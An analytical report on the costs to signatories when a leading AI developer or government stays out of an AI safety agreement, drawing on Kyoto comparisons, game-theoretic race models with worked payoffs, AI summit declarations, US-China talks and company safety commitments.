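If the members of an agreement fund a joint inspectorate, the leader's absence leaves fewer parties to pay for it. Suppose it costs $100 million a year and the leader would have paid 40%. Without the leader, the others' bill rises from $60 million to $100 million. But if the leader owns most of the data centres, inspectors have far less to inspect without it, and the others could end up paying less. The Kyoto forecasts can't be used to estimate this because they covered the cost of emission cuts and permits but not of inspection.

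Existing rules mostly avoid the problem by making each developer pay its own costs. Under the Illinois law, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The number of other developers with the same duty can affect what each one pays only by changing auditors' fees.

If the leader joins, its demand would raise audit fees at first, but may also draw more people into the trade, which could lower them. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that the Illinois law will increase the supply of auditors and improve their methods. There is no reliable market price yet. As The Future Society noted in 2023, academics and non-profits did most external testing, so their fees were a poor guide to what a commercial service would cost. The Illinois audit is also cheaper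 to provide than a full safety test, since it checks whether a developer follows its own published framework, and the NYU centre calls it "relatively modest".

### Safety research

Safety research costs members no more when a developer outside the agreement reads it. They lose that developer's contribution, but they spend more only if they try to replace it. After years of running their game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to doubt that laboratories and states would contribute equally to safety, and concluded that a few well-resourced actors could add a great deal.

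A leader that withholds its own research does more harm. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work. Members whose models lack them could spend years on a problem the leader has already solved, or be unable to solve it. They also point out that some safety research makes models more capable, so members may have to choose between keeping a safety method secret, which leaves the leader's models more dangerous, and publishing it, which may help a competitor.

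A limit on compute might lead to useful research. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to do more with less computing power. Members under a cap would have a similar reason to use compute more efficiently, and their compliance costs could fall over time. If they published their methods, the developer that stayed out could use them with far more chips. Bornstein and Bedi say large companies already do this with academic work.

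With a fixed limit for each developer, this incentive would remain even if the leader stayed out. In Buchner and colleagues' model of the Kyoto Protocol, it weakened because the permit price fell.

### Weaker terms

If a leader stays out, negotiators could loosen the AI agreement's terms, as the Kyoto Protocol's remaining members did, to protect their companies from an unrestrained competitor. They could also make the terms stricter, because they would not have to accept the weak terms a reluctant leader may demand as a condition of joining.

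Europe has recently softened its rules, for mixed reasons. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Perugini recounts in *Europe’s regulatory double bind* that an amending law has postponed them, which spares companies some costs for now. But the technical standards that companies needed were late, and European companies had also asked for a delay, so the postponement can't be attributed to American absence. It also concerns everyday uses of AI rather than the most dangerous models.

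### Foreign rules that an abstainer follows anyway

Companies that sell in the EU sometimes follow its rules elsewhere too, because they find one version of a product cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect. AI World's summary of work by Siegmann and Anderljung distinguishes between companies extending EU-compliant products worldwide and governments copying the law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to lead to both.

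If companies in a country that stays out follow the members' rules, they bear similar costs, and the members lose less by complying. Members of the Kyoto Protocol had no such relief, because a country without a target could export steel to them however much carbon its mills emitted.

The evidence so far comes mainly from what companies write. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on data from 2,973 companies. Of the firms that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That figure doesn't measure how many foreign companies follow the Act. Many of the firms that cite it may sell in Europe and be legally required to comply there, which doesn't show how they behave elsewhere. The analysis calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

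*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looks at Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, about a month after the AI Act's transparency duties began. Of 1,394 descriptions of models, datasets and applications that mention the Act, 1,128 contain only short statements, which are mostly about who is responsible for complying and seldom explain how anyone complies. The study covers only descriptions that name the Act, so it could miss developers who comply without mentioning it.

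The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes American firms that responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. A privacy setting is easier to confine to Europe than a safety test, because a developer that has tested a model for Europe has little reason to ignore the results in America. It could still release the model there without the safeguards that Europe requires. A limit on training would spread beyond Europe less easily, because a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without offering it to Europeans.

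Even if Washington stays out of an agreement, American companies face rules at home that resemble the international ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state laws and bills, including those of California, New York and Illinois, share core priorities with foreign approaches. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that companies will avoid having different safety practices in different states. Developers in member countries would then be at less of a disadvantage against American competitors, at least on testing and reporting.

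### The channels compared

None of these AI studies compares a signatory's costs when a leading developer is inside an agreement with its costs when that developer is outside, as economists did for Kyoto. The directions of effect in the table are therefore mostly inferences, even where some of the underlying facts are measurements.

| Channel | Climate counterpart | Effect of the leader's absence on members | Evidence for AI |
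|---|---|---|---|
| Permit prices | The main source of Kyoto's expected savings | Cheaper for buyers if the leader would have bought permits | None, as no market exists |
| Chips and researchers | Fuel prices | Probably dearer | Conjecture, plus role-playing games |
| Independent testers | None in the Kyoto forecasts | Cheaper at first, unclear later | Conjecture |
| Customers and investment | Leakage through trade | Dearer, especially under limits on training | Weak: data on late launches, with no strong link to the AI Act |
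| Joint inspection | None in the Kyoto forecasts | Dearer if the cost is fixed, perhaps cheaper if it depends on the number of sites | Conjecture |
| Safety research | Research on saving energy | Dearer if the leader withholds its work | Expert judgement |
| Weaker terms | Looser targets after 2001 | Cheaper, with less safety | No clear case |
| Foreign rules followed anyway | None under Kyoto | Smaller competitive loss | Moderate for what companies disclose, weak for what they do |

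## What do models of an AI race say about holding back while a rival continues?

In the coalition model, an abstainer harms the signatories only by failing to help. In models of an AI race, one party's win is also another's loss. In most of these models, a party does best to race if its rival is certain to race. That result depends heavily on the assumption that one more racer adds little or no danger. A party can do better by holding back, even while its rival continues, if its racing would add a lot of danger and it has little chance of winning.

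### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

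A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when each of the n teams chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity, e, is halved, two teams take every precaution, while five still face a 60% chance of disaster.

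If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the first and the second matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which gives it a 30% chance of a safe win worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by reducing safety. With a gap of 0.4, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.8.

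A signatory that slows down behind a leader that stayed out of the agreement could therefore make everyone safer, because the leader has less reason to hurry. However, Armstrong and colleagues model teams that each choose whatever safety level suits them, with no agreement between them.

### Two countries and a shared cost

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a contest between two identical countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk.

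The first country to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In that case the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to do what the other does. Restraint is then stable as long as each expects the other to hold back.

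If its rival accelerates, a country always does best to accelerate too. With invented values of 100 for A, 40 for B, 0.3 for x and 20 for c, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 50 by accelerating and 38 by holding back, a difference of 12 (0.2 × 60). If c were 1,000, both payoffs would be 980 lower, but the difference would still be 12, because the rival has already caused the whole shared cost and the other country cannot reduce it.

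Abraham and colleagues' model assumes that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. They list this as a limitation and say that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. In the example, a country should hold back if its own acceleration would add more than 12 to the shared loss.

Abraham and colleagues also examine a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn income from ordinary AI in the meantime. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development earns more until then. This income could also justify restraint against a rival that never slows down. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the slower country in the example needs to earn only about 1.3 more per round than it would by accelerating. They exclude this possibility by assuming that a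 country prefers to accelerate against a rival that always does.

### A leader with an 80% chance of winning

In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two powers would join an agreement and when they would keep it. The guarantees are devices on AI chips that could prove how an owner has used the chips or block forbidden uses.

In their model, the agreement is worth 1 to each power and winning a race is worth U. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If one side breaks the agreement, the other responds and an open race begins. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it does not, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability w. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

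U × (1 − d) × w < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest values of 1.5 for U and 0.1 for d. The agreement is then stable as long as the side that defects first has less than a 74% chance of winning.

They apply the same reasoning to joining, where a side's chance of winning, w, also reflects how far ahead it already is. They argue that even a side with an 80% chance of winning may gain by joining, given plausible values. It would not gain at their own example values, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a win worth 1.5 times the agreement, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much as the agreement. With the other values unchanged, the claim holds if the chance of catastrophe is above about 17%, or if winning is worth less than about 1.39 times the agreement. If the leader values winning at twice the agreement, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 37.5%. The weaker side can also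 offer concessions, which at the example values would have to raise the agreement's worth to the leader by more than 8%.

Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that cooperation is stable, whatever the odds of winning, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/U. They mistakenly write the threshold as 1/U, which makes it 67% instead of 33% at their example value of U.

All these figures compare an agreement with an open race, so they do not apply to a party that holds back while its rival races. Such a party would have poor prospects in this model, which treats losing as being as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie call that assumption unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

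### Pausing alone

The appendix to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the case of a state that pauses while its rival races. In the model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, could develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a win by a state that paused carries none.

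A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe is worth −K, and K can be far above 1. A state whose rival races should pause if

K > [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × L − 1

Here s is the racer's safety level of 0.85, L is the state's chance of losing if both race, e is the base of natural logarithms, and σ measures technological uncertainty. When σ is high, a lead in capability or a burst of speed has less effect on who wins.

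The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for a rival that pauses, to three settings. The gap between frontrunner and laggard is 0.2 on the model's scale, which gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning at low uncertainty and 73% at higher uncertainty. Each figure in the table is the minimum ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of a safe win at which the state should pause.

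| | Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal states, rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| Laggard, frontrunner pauses | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Laggard, frontrunner races | 16.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Frontrunner, laggard races | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

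The laggard has the strongest reason to keep racing, even though it will probably lose, because only the winner's precautions affect the risk. In the first setting, pausing while the frontrunner races cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 3% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 14.6%.

### A signatory with a one-in-five chance

None of these models includes a third party that has signed an agreement with others while a leader stays out. Abraham, Aarne and Roussel and their co-authors all model two rivals. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams but don't model an agreement. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, also allows any number, but studies a voluntary broker that arranges deals between developers and spends its fees on safety research. Roussel and colleagues leave models with more players to future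 work and expect that additional players would make a moratorium harder to justify.

In an invented example, a signatory values winning at 1, losing safely at V, and catastrophe at 0. The abstainer is certain to race. The probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if only the abstainer races and 0.4 if both do. If the signatory resumes racing and no catastrophe occurs, it has a 0.2 chance of winning.

Value of holding back: 0.8V

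Value of racing: 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8V)

The signatory does better by holding back if V, the value of losing the race safely relative to winning it, is above 0.375. If a second racer raises the risk only to 0.25, racing is worth 0.75 × (0.2 + 0.8V), and holding back is better only if V is above 0.75.

In general, let q be the signatory's chance of winning, a the risk if only the abstainer races, and b the risk if both race. Restraint pays when

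V > q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (b − a)]

q(1 − b) is the signatory's chance of a safe win, and b − a is the risk it adds by racing. The table gives the lowest V at which restraint is better for the signatory than racing when the abstainer alone creates a 20% risk.

| Signatory's chance of winning | No added risk (20%) | Risk rises to 25% | Risk rises to 30% | Risk rises to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
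| 10% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

The column with no added risk matches Abraham and colleagues' result. When a second racer does no harm, anyone who prefers winning to losing does better by racing, however small the chance of winning. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model is close to that case. Its threshold of 16.4 corresponds to a V of 0.94 on the scale used here.

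The formula assumes that the other signatories stay in the agreement. If this signatory's departure leads another member to resume racing and the risk rises to 50%, restraint is the better choice for any V above 0.25. A signatory therefore has more reason to stay if its exit would start others racing.

### When restraint spreads and when rivals exploit it

Whether one party's restraint encourages another's depends on how much danger one racer creates and how much a second adds. In the two-country example with A at 100 and B at 40, accelerating is worth 12, so either danger can deter a country from accelerating only if the country's loss from it exceeds 12.

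| | Second racer adds less than 12 | Second racer adds more than 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First racer costs less than 12 | Each races whatever the other does | Each does the opposite of the other |
| First racer costs more than 12 | Each copies the other | Each holds back whatever the other does |

In the lower left cell, each country races only because it expects the other to, so a believable pause by one gives the other a reason to pause. The thresholds calculated for two equal states follow the same pattern. At low uncertainty, a state whose rival races should pause only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival pauses, the threshold falls to 1.6.

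In the upper right cell, a country does better by racing if its rival holds back, and by holding back if its rival races. Suppose the first racer lowers each country's payoff by 5 and the second lowers it by another 15. Against a rival that holds back, a country gets 77 by racing and 70 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets 50 by racing and 53 by holding back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A leader that refuses to stop then pushes the others to hold back, much as an early refusal to sign does in Barrett's coalition model. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they base that view on a model in which the second racer does not lower payoffs any further.

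Holding back can also reduce a state's chance of winning without changing what its rival does. In the winner-takes-all setting with low uncertainty, if both states consider catastrophe twice as bad as a win is good, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It would arise if the leader joined an agreement and a weaker power stayed out.

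### Is unilateral restraint self-defeating?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the risk of even an enormous catastrophe does not deter the racers. In the model, two powers each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever power deploys first, so it does not affect either power's choice between deploying first and letting the other do so.

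Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI has a 60% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each power 100. Deploying first is better than coming second if 60% of the prize exceeds 10, so for any prize above 16.7. But with the risk of catastrophe included, deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 83.3. If the prize is between these two figures, each power deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by letting the other go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it: if a catastrophe costs 200, the upper limit rises to 150 and the lower one does not move.

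Concern about safety can speed up the race. If a power thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%, it also avoids an expected loss of 20 by deploying first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and says Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified racing this way.

The cancellation fails if the signatory's system is less safe than the leader's. A small signatory may know that it has fewer safety researchers than the leader. If the leader's system has a 90% chance of being safe and the signatory's has 60%, a prize of 50 isn't worth racing for. The signatory would expect to win 30, spend 10 and lose another 30 through the extra danger, for a net loss of 10. A worse catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to hold back.

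The argument also requires that the leader behave the same whether or not anyone is close behind. In Tan's model, a system becomes safer the longer its developer studies it before deployment. If the leader would use a wider lead to take more time, a signatory lowers the risk by holding back, and the two options being compared no longer carry the same risk. Tan contrasts this model with Abraham and colleagues' model, which describes the choice before a race begins and allows stable cooperation. But both models imply the same choice for a country whose rival is already accelerating, and for the same reason.

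In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in nobody's interest. In their payoff table, two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that is certain its rival will race therefore still does better by racing, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think it is unrealistic.

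Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why restraint makes a rival less likely to race. A state that races may convince its rival that it must race too, and a state that holds back can still use deterrence or offer cooperation. If the rival would certainly race against a state that races, then under their payoffs, holding back is the better choice as long as it lowers the chance that the rival races to below two-thirds. That fraction is only illustrative, because they intend the payoffs only to rank the outcomes.

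One argument that an AI race was not inevitable rested on evidence from July 2025: low government investment in frontier systems, researchers moving between laboratories and countries, and the open release of many advanced models. Such evidence can go out of date quickly. Even so, a leader that refuses to sign an agreement has not necessarily decided to race at full speed.

The argument that holding back can influence a rival works better for great powers than for small signatories. The United States and China watch each other, so a pause by one could change the other's plans. A middle-sized country that slows its laboratories is unlikely to affect either of them, so it has to justify its restraint mainly by the danger it avoids adding and its small chance of winning the race.

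### How much the answer depends on catastrophe

In the signatory's example, a second racer doubles the risk from 20% to 40%, and restraint is the better choice when V is above 0.375. If the risk instead doubles from 2% to 4%, V has to be above 0.91. If it doubles from 40% to 80%, a V of just over 0.09 is enough.

Even a government that thinks the total risk from AI is high may still decide against holding back, because its own restraint would barely reduce that risk. If the abstainer alone brings the risk to 40% and the signatory would raise it only to 41%, V has to exceed 0.92 for holding back to be worthwhile.

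The available figures describe the total risk from AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because they consider a world without coordination. Roussel and colleagues use 15% for catastrophe more broadly, partly because 38% to 51% of the researchers gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. These figures are opinions, and they don't show how much risk one more developer would add. The race models assume this added risk instead of estimating it.

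The danger that a lagging developer adds probably depends on the type of risk. If the danger comes only from the most capable system in the world, a developer that is far behind adds little directly. It could add much more to the danger of misuse, because each new group with a powerful model gives criminals another place to steal one. A lagging developer can also add danger indirectly by getting close enough to the leader that the leader cuts its precautions, as in the original race model.

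### How much it depends on a decisive advantage

The value of losing safely, V, depends on what the winner could do to everyone else. Advocates of racing often expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate all other states. If losing to such a winner is as bad as a catastrophe, V is 0. In the example, holding back is then worth 0 and racing is worth 0.12, so the signatory races despite its poor chances.

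Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain so much. They suggest that dominance may require a very large lead in capability, not just a single step over a close competitor. Competitors can steal models, train their own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage its data centres. Military strength also depends on making weapons in large numbers, which better software may not speed up much at first. These obstacles may not last, since AI could also improve a leader's defences against theft and sabotage.

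The case for racing weakens if the loser keeps part of the benefit. Kapelko's condition for the "suicide region" implies that, when a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each power, as in the earlier example, the region disappears once the loser receives at least four-ninths of the prize. The effect is smaller in the calculations for a lone pause, where reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 16.4 to 11.2, which is still very high.

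Holding back can reduce V over time. If a decisive advantage requires a large lead, a signatory that pauses for years while the leader continues helps to create that lead. A country might rightly hold back when V is 0.6, then do better to race once V has fallen below 0.375. By then its chance of winning may also have fallen, which lowers that threshold. Whether it can still change course depends on how soon it notices the widening gap and how fast it can respond.

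Signatories to the same agreement may also place very different values on losing safely. In terms of the original race model, this value, V, is 1 minus enmity, so the first version of the example favours restraint if enmity is below 0.625. An ally that expects to buy the leader's AI and keep the leader's protection could be well below that level. A country that expects the leader to use AI against it could be above 0.625, and would then have reason to resume racing even if it faced the same odds as the ally.

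## What has happened when AI developers or governments stayed out?

When a leading developer has stayed out of an AI agreement, others have usually signed anyway, and none has clearly left in response. They had little reason to leave, because almost none of the agreements required anything expensive. Some companies did accept costly pauses in 2026, but those companies were leaders themselves.

### Summit declarations

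Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023 and issued declarations that are not legally binding. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the declaration at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. They acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep working on the problem together.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

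The other countries remained signatories even though the United States refused to sign. The statement did not limit any model or provide for inspections, so leaving would not have saved them compliance costs or recovered any competitive loss. The American refusal therefore gave them no new reason to leave.

A year later, in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that mostly promoted voluntary initiatives. This time the United States, China and the United Kingdom all signed. The head of the American delegation said at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI, so the US government evidently saw no conflict between signing and keeping its existing policy. The New Delhi text was no stricter than the Paris text Britain had complained about, so Britain's stated reasons for not signing in 2025 may not have been the whole explanation.

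### Military AI

A separate series of summits deals with AI in warfare. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final pledge, according to Asia Financial. The signatories included South Korea, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

The pledge contained 20 principles. Signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and agreed to encourage clear chains of command and to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". They also stressed risk assessments, testing, and operator training.

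The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves when their adversaries don't. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the document was not binding.

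Around 60 countries had endorsed each of the two earlier texts, so support fell by about 40%. The fall can't be attributed entirely to the absence of the United States and China. China had already stayed out of the 2024 text, which about 60 countries endorsed, and the terms became more specific in 2026, when the United States dropped out.

### Did wider signature come with weaker terms?

The table covers six of these texts. China endorsed the first of the two earlier military texts, a short call to action agreed at The Hague, although Asia Financial says China endorsed neither.

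| Text | Endorsed by | US | China | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognition of risks, further talks |
| Military AI, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes | General call for responsible use |
| Military AI, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No | "Blueprint for action" |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Broad aims such as openness and sustainability |
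| Military AI, Spain, 2026 | 35 countries | No | No | 20 principles on responsibility, testing and oversight |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Voluntary initiatives |

Both leaders signed only the three texts that required very little. The most useful comparison is between the two texts of February 2026, which came about two weeks apart, when the same governments were in power in the United States and China. Both governments rejected 20 principles on weapons and accepted a general text on the benefits and risks of AI. This fits Finus's argument that modest terms keep more parties in an agreement. However, the texts differed in subject as well as detail, and states guard their freedom more closely in military matters than elsewhere.

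The United States did not sign the Paris statement, even though its terms were weak. A new American administration, hostile to joint statements about regulating AI, had taken office three weeks before the summit. The counts also exaggerate the trend in the civilian summits, because Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting and New Delhi was open to far more countries.

Some agreements may have weak terms because their hosts wanted more signatures. A host that wants every large power to sign has a reason to cut whatever one of them dislikes. In that case, a leader can shape an agreement by making its reluctance known before the drafting ends, as Russia and Japan did with their Kyoto targets.

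### The United States and China talk to each other

The United States and China refused the pledge in Spain but later began to discuss AI directly. Their officials raised it during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later, President Xi visited the White House, where he urged safeguards and President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

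CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the visit still produced an agreement to set up a safety channel. It also produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". By 2 October, however, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

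In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the US-China AI dialogue had begun. He described a direct line for either side to quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If that happens, it will be the first part of these contacts to directly involve the labs' work, but it won't oblige anyone to adopt those practices.

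Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

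The understanding overlaps with the pledge that both countries had declined to sign nine months earlier, which included human responsibility for weapons among its principles. The two countries accepted a narrower version of that principle between themselves, without a written agreement. Presidents Biden and Xi had gone somewhat further in 2024, when both governments stated in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

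None of this slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. VOA reports that at the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

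For other countries, a working hotline between the United States and China would reduce the risk that an AI accident turns into a military crisis, and they would not have to give anything in return. But it would not help a country whose laboratories are holding back while American and Chinese ones continue. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

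### Company codes and accords

Companies have been invited to sign more commitments than governments have. The first large set came from the White House in 2023. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments on testing and security, and Apple joined them a year later (The White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding on paper. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to define which risks from their models would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. A few more companies joined later, but DeepSeek did not.

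Each company chose its own limits, and nobody penalised those that missed the deadline. By the end of 2025, only about a dozen of the roughly 20 signatories had published a framework, but the rest remained signatories. Membership is a poor measure of what companies did in this case, because a company could ignore an inconvenient promise without the embarrassment of leaving.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law, the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts of the code, particularly those on copyright.

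Other leading companies did not follow Meta. OpenAI had already said it would sign. After Meta refused, Anthropic and Google announced that they would sign too, though Google warned that the code and the Act could slow AI in Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral were also on the first list of signatories, which included no major Chinese developer.

Meta avoided few legal duties by staying out of the code, because the AI Act applies to it either way and a company outside the code has to prove its compliance in some other way. Signing therefore put Google at little disadvantage against Meta. Signatories would also have kept nearly all their legal duties if they had left, so their staying does not show that they would keep to an equally strict limit that was purely voluntary.

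The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, has no such law behind it. It asks companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then examines the controls, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore decide how thorough its outside examination will be.

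Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
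|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Joined | Joined | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Joined | Joined | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Joined | Joined | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not join | Joined | Safety chapter only | Signed |

Each of these companies has joined at least one agreement. Meta, the clearest abstainer in Europe, was the main author of the American accord. Mark Zuckerberg proposed it at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted it, according to reports cited in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft accepted the European code but not the accord, so a general dislike of safety commitments can hardly explain their absence from the accord. Their absence may matter less than Meta's would have, because the developers with the strongest models signed.

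### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have planned for abstainers in their own safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

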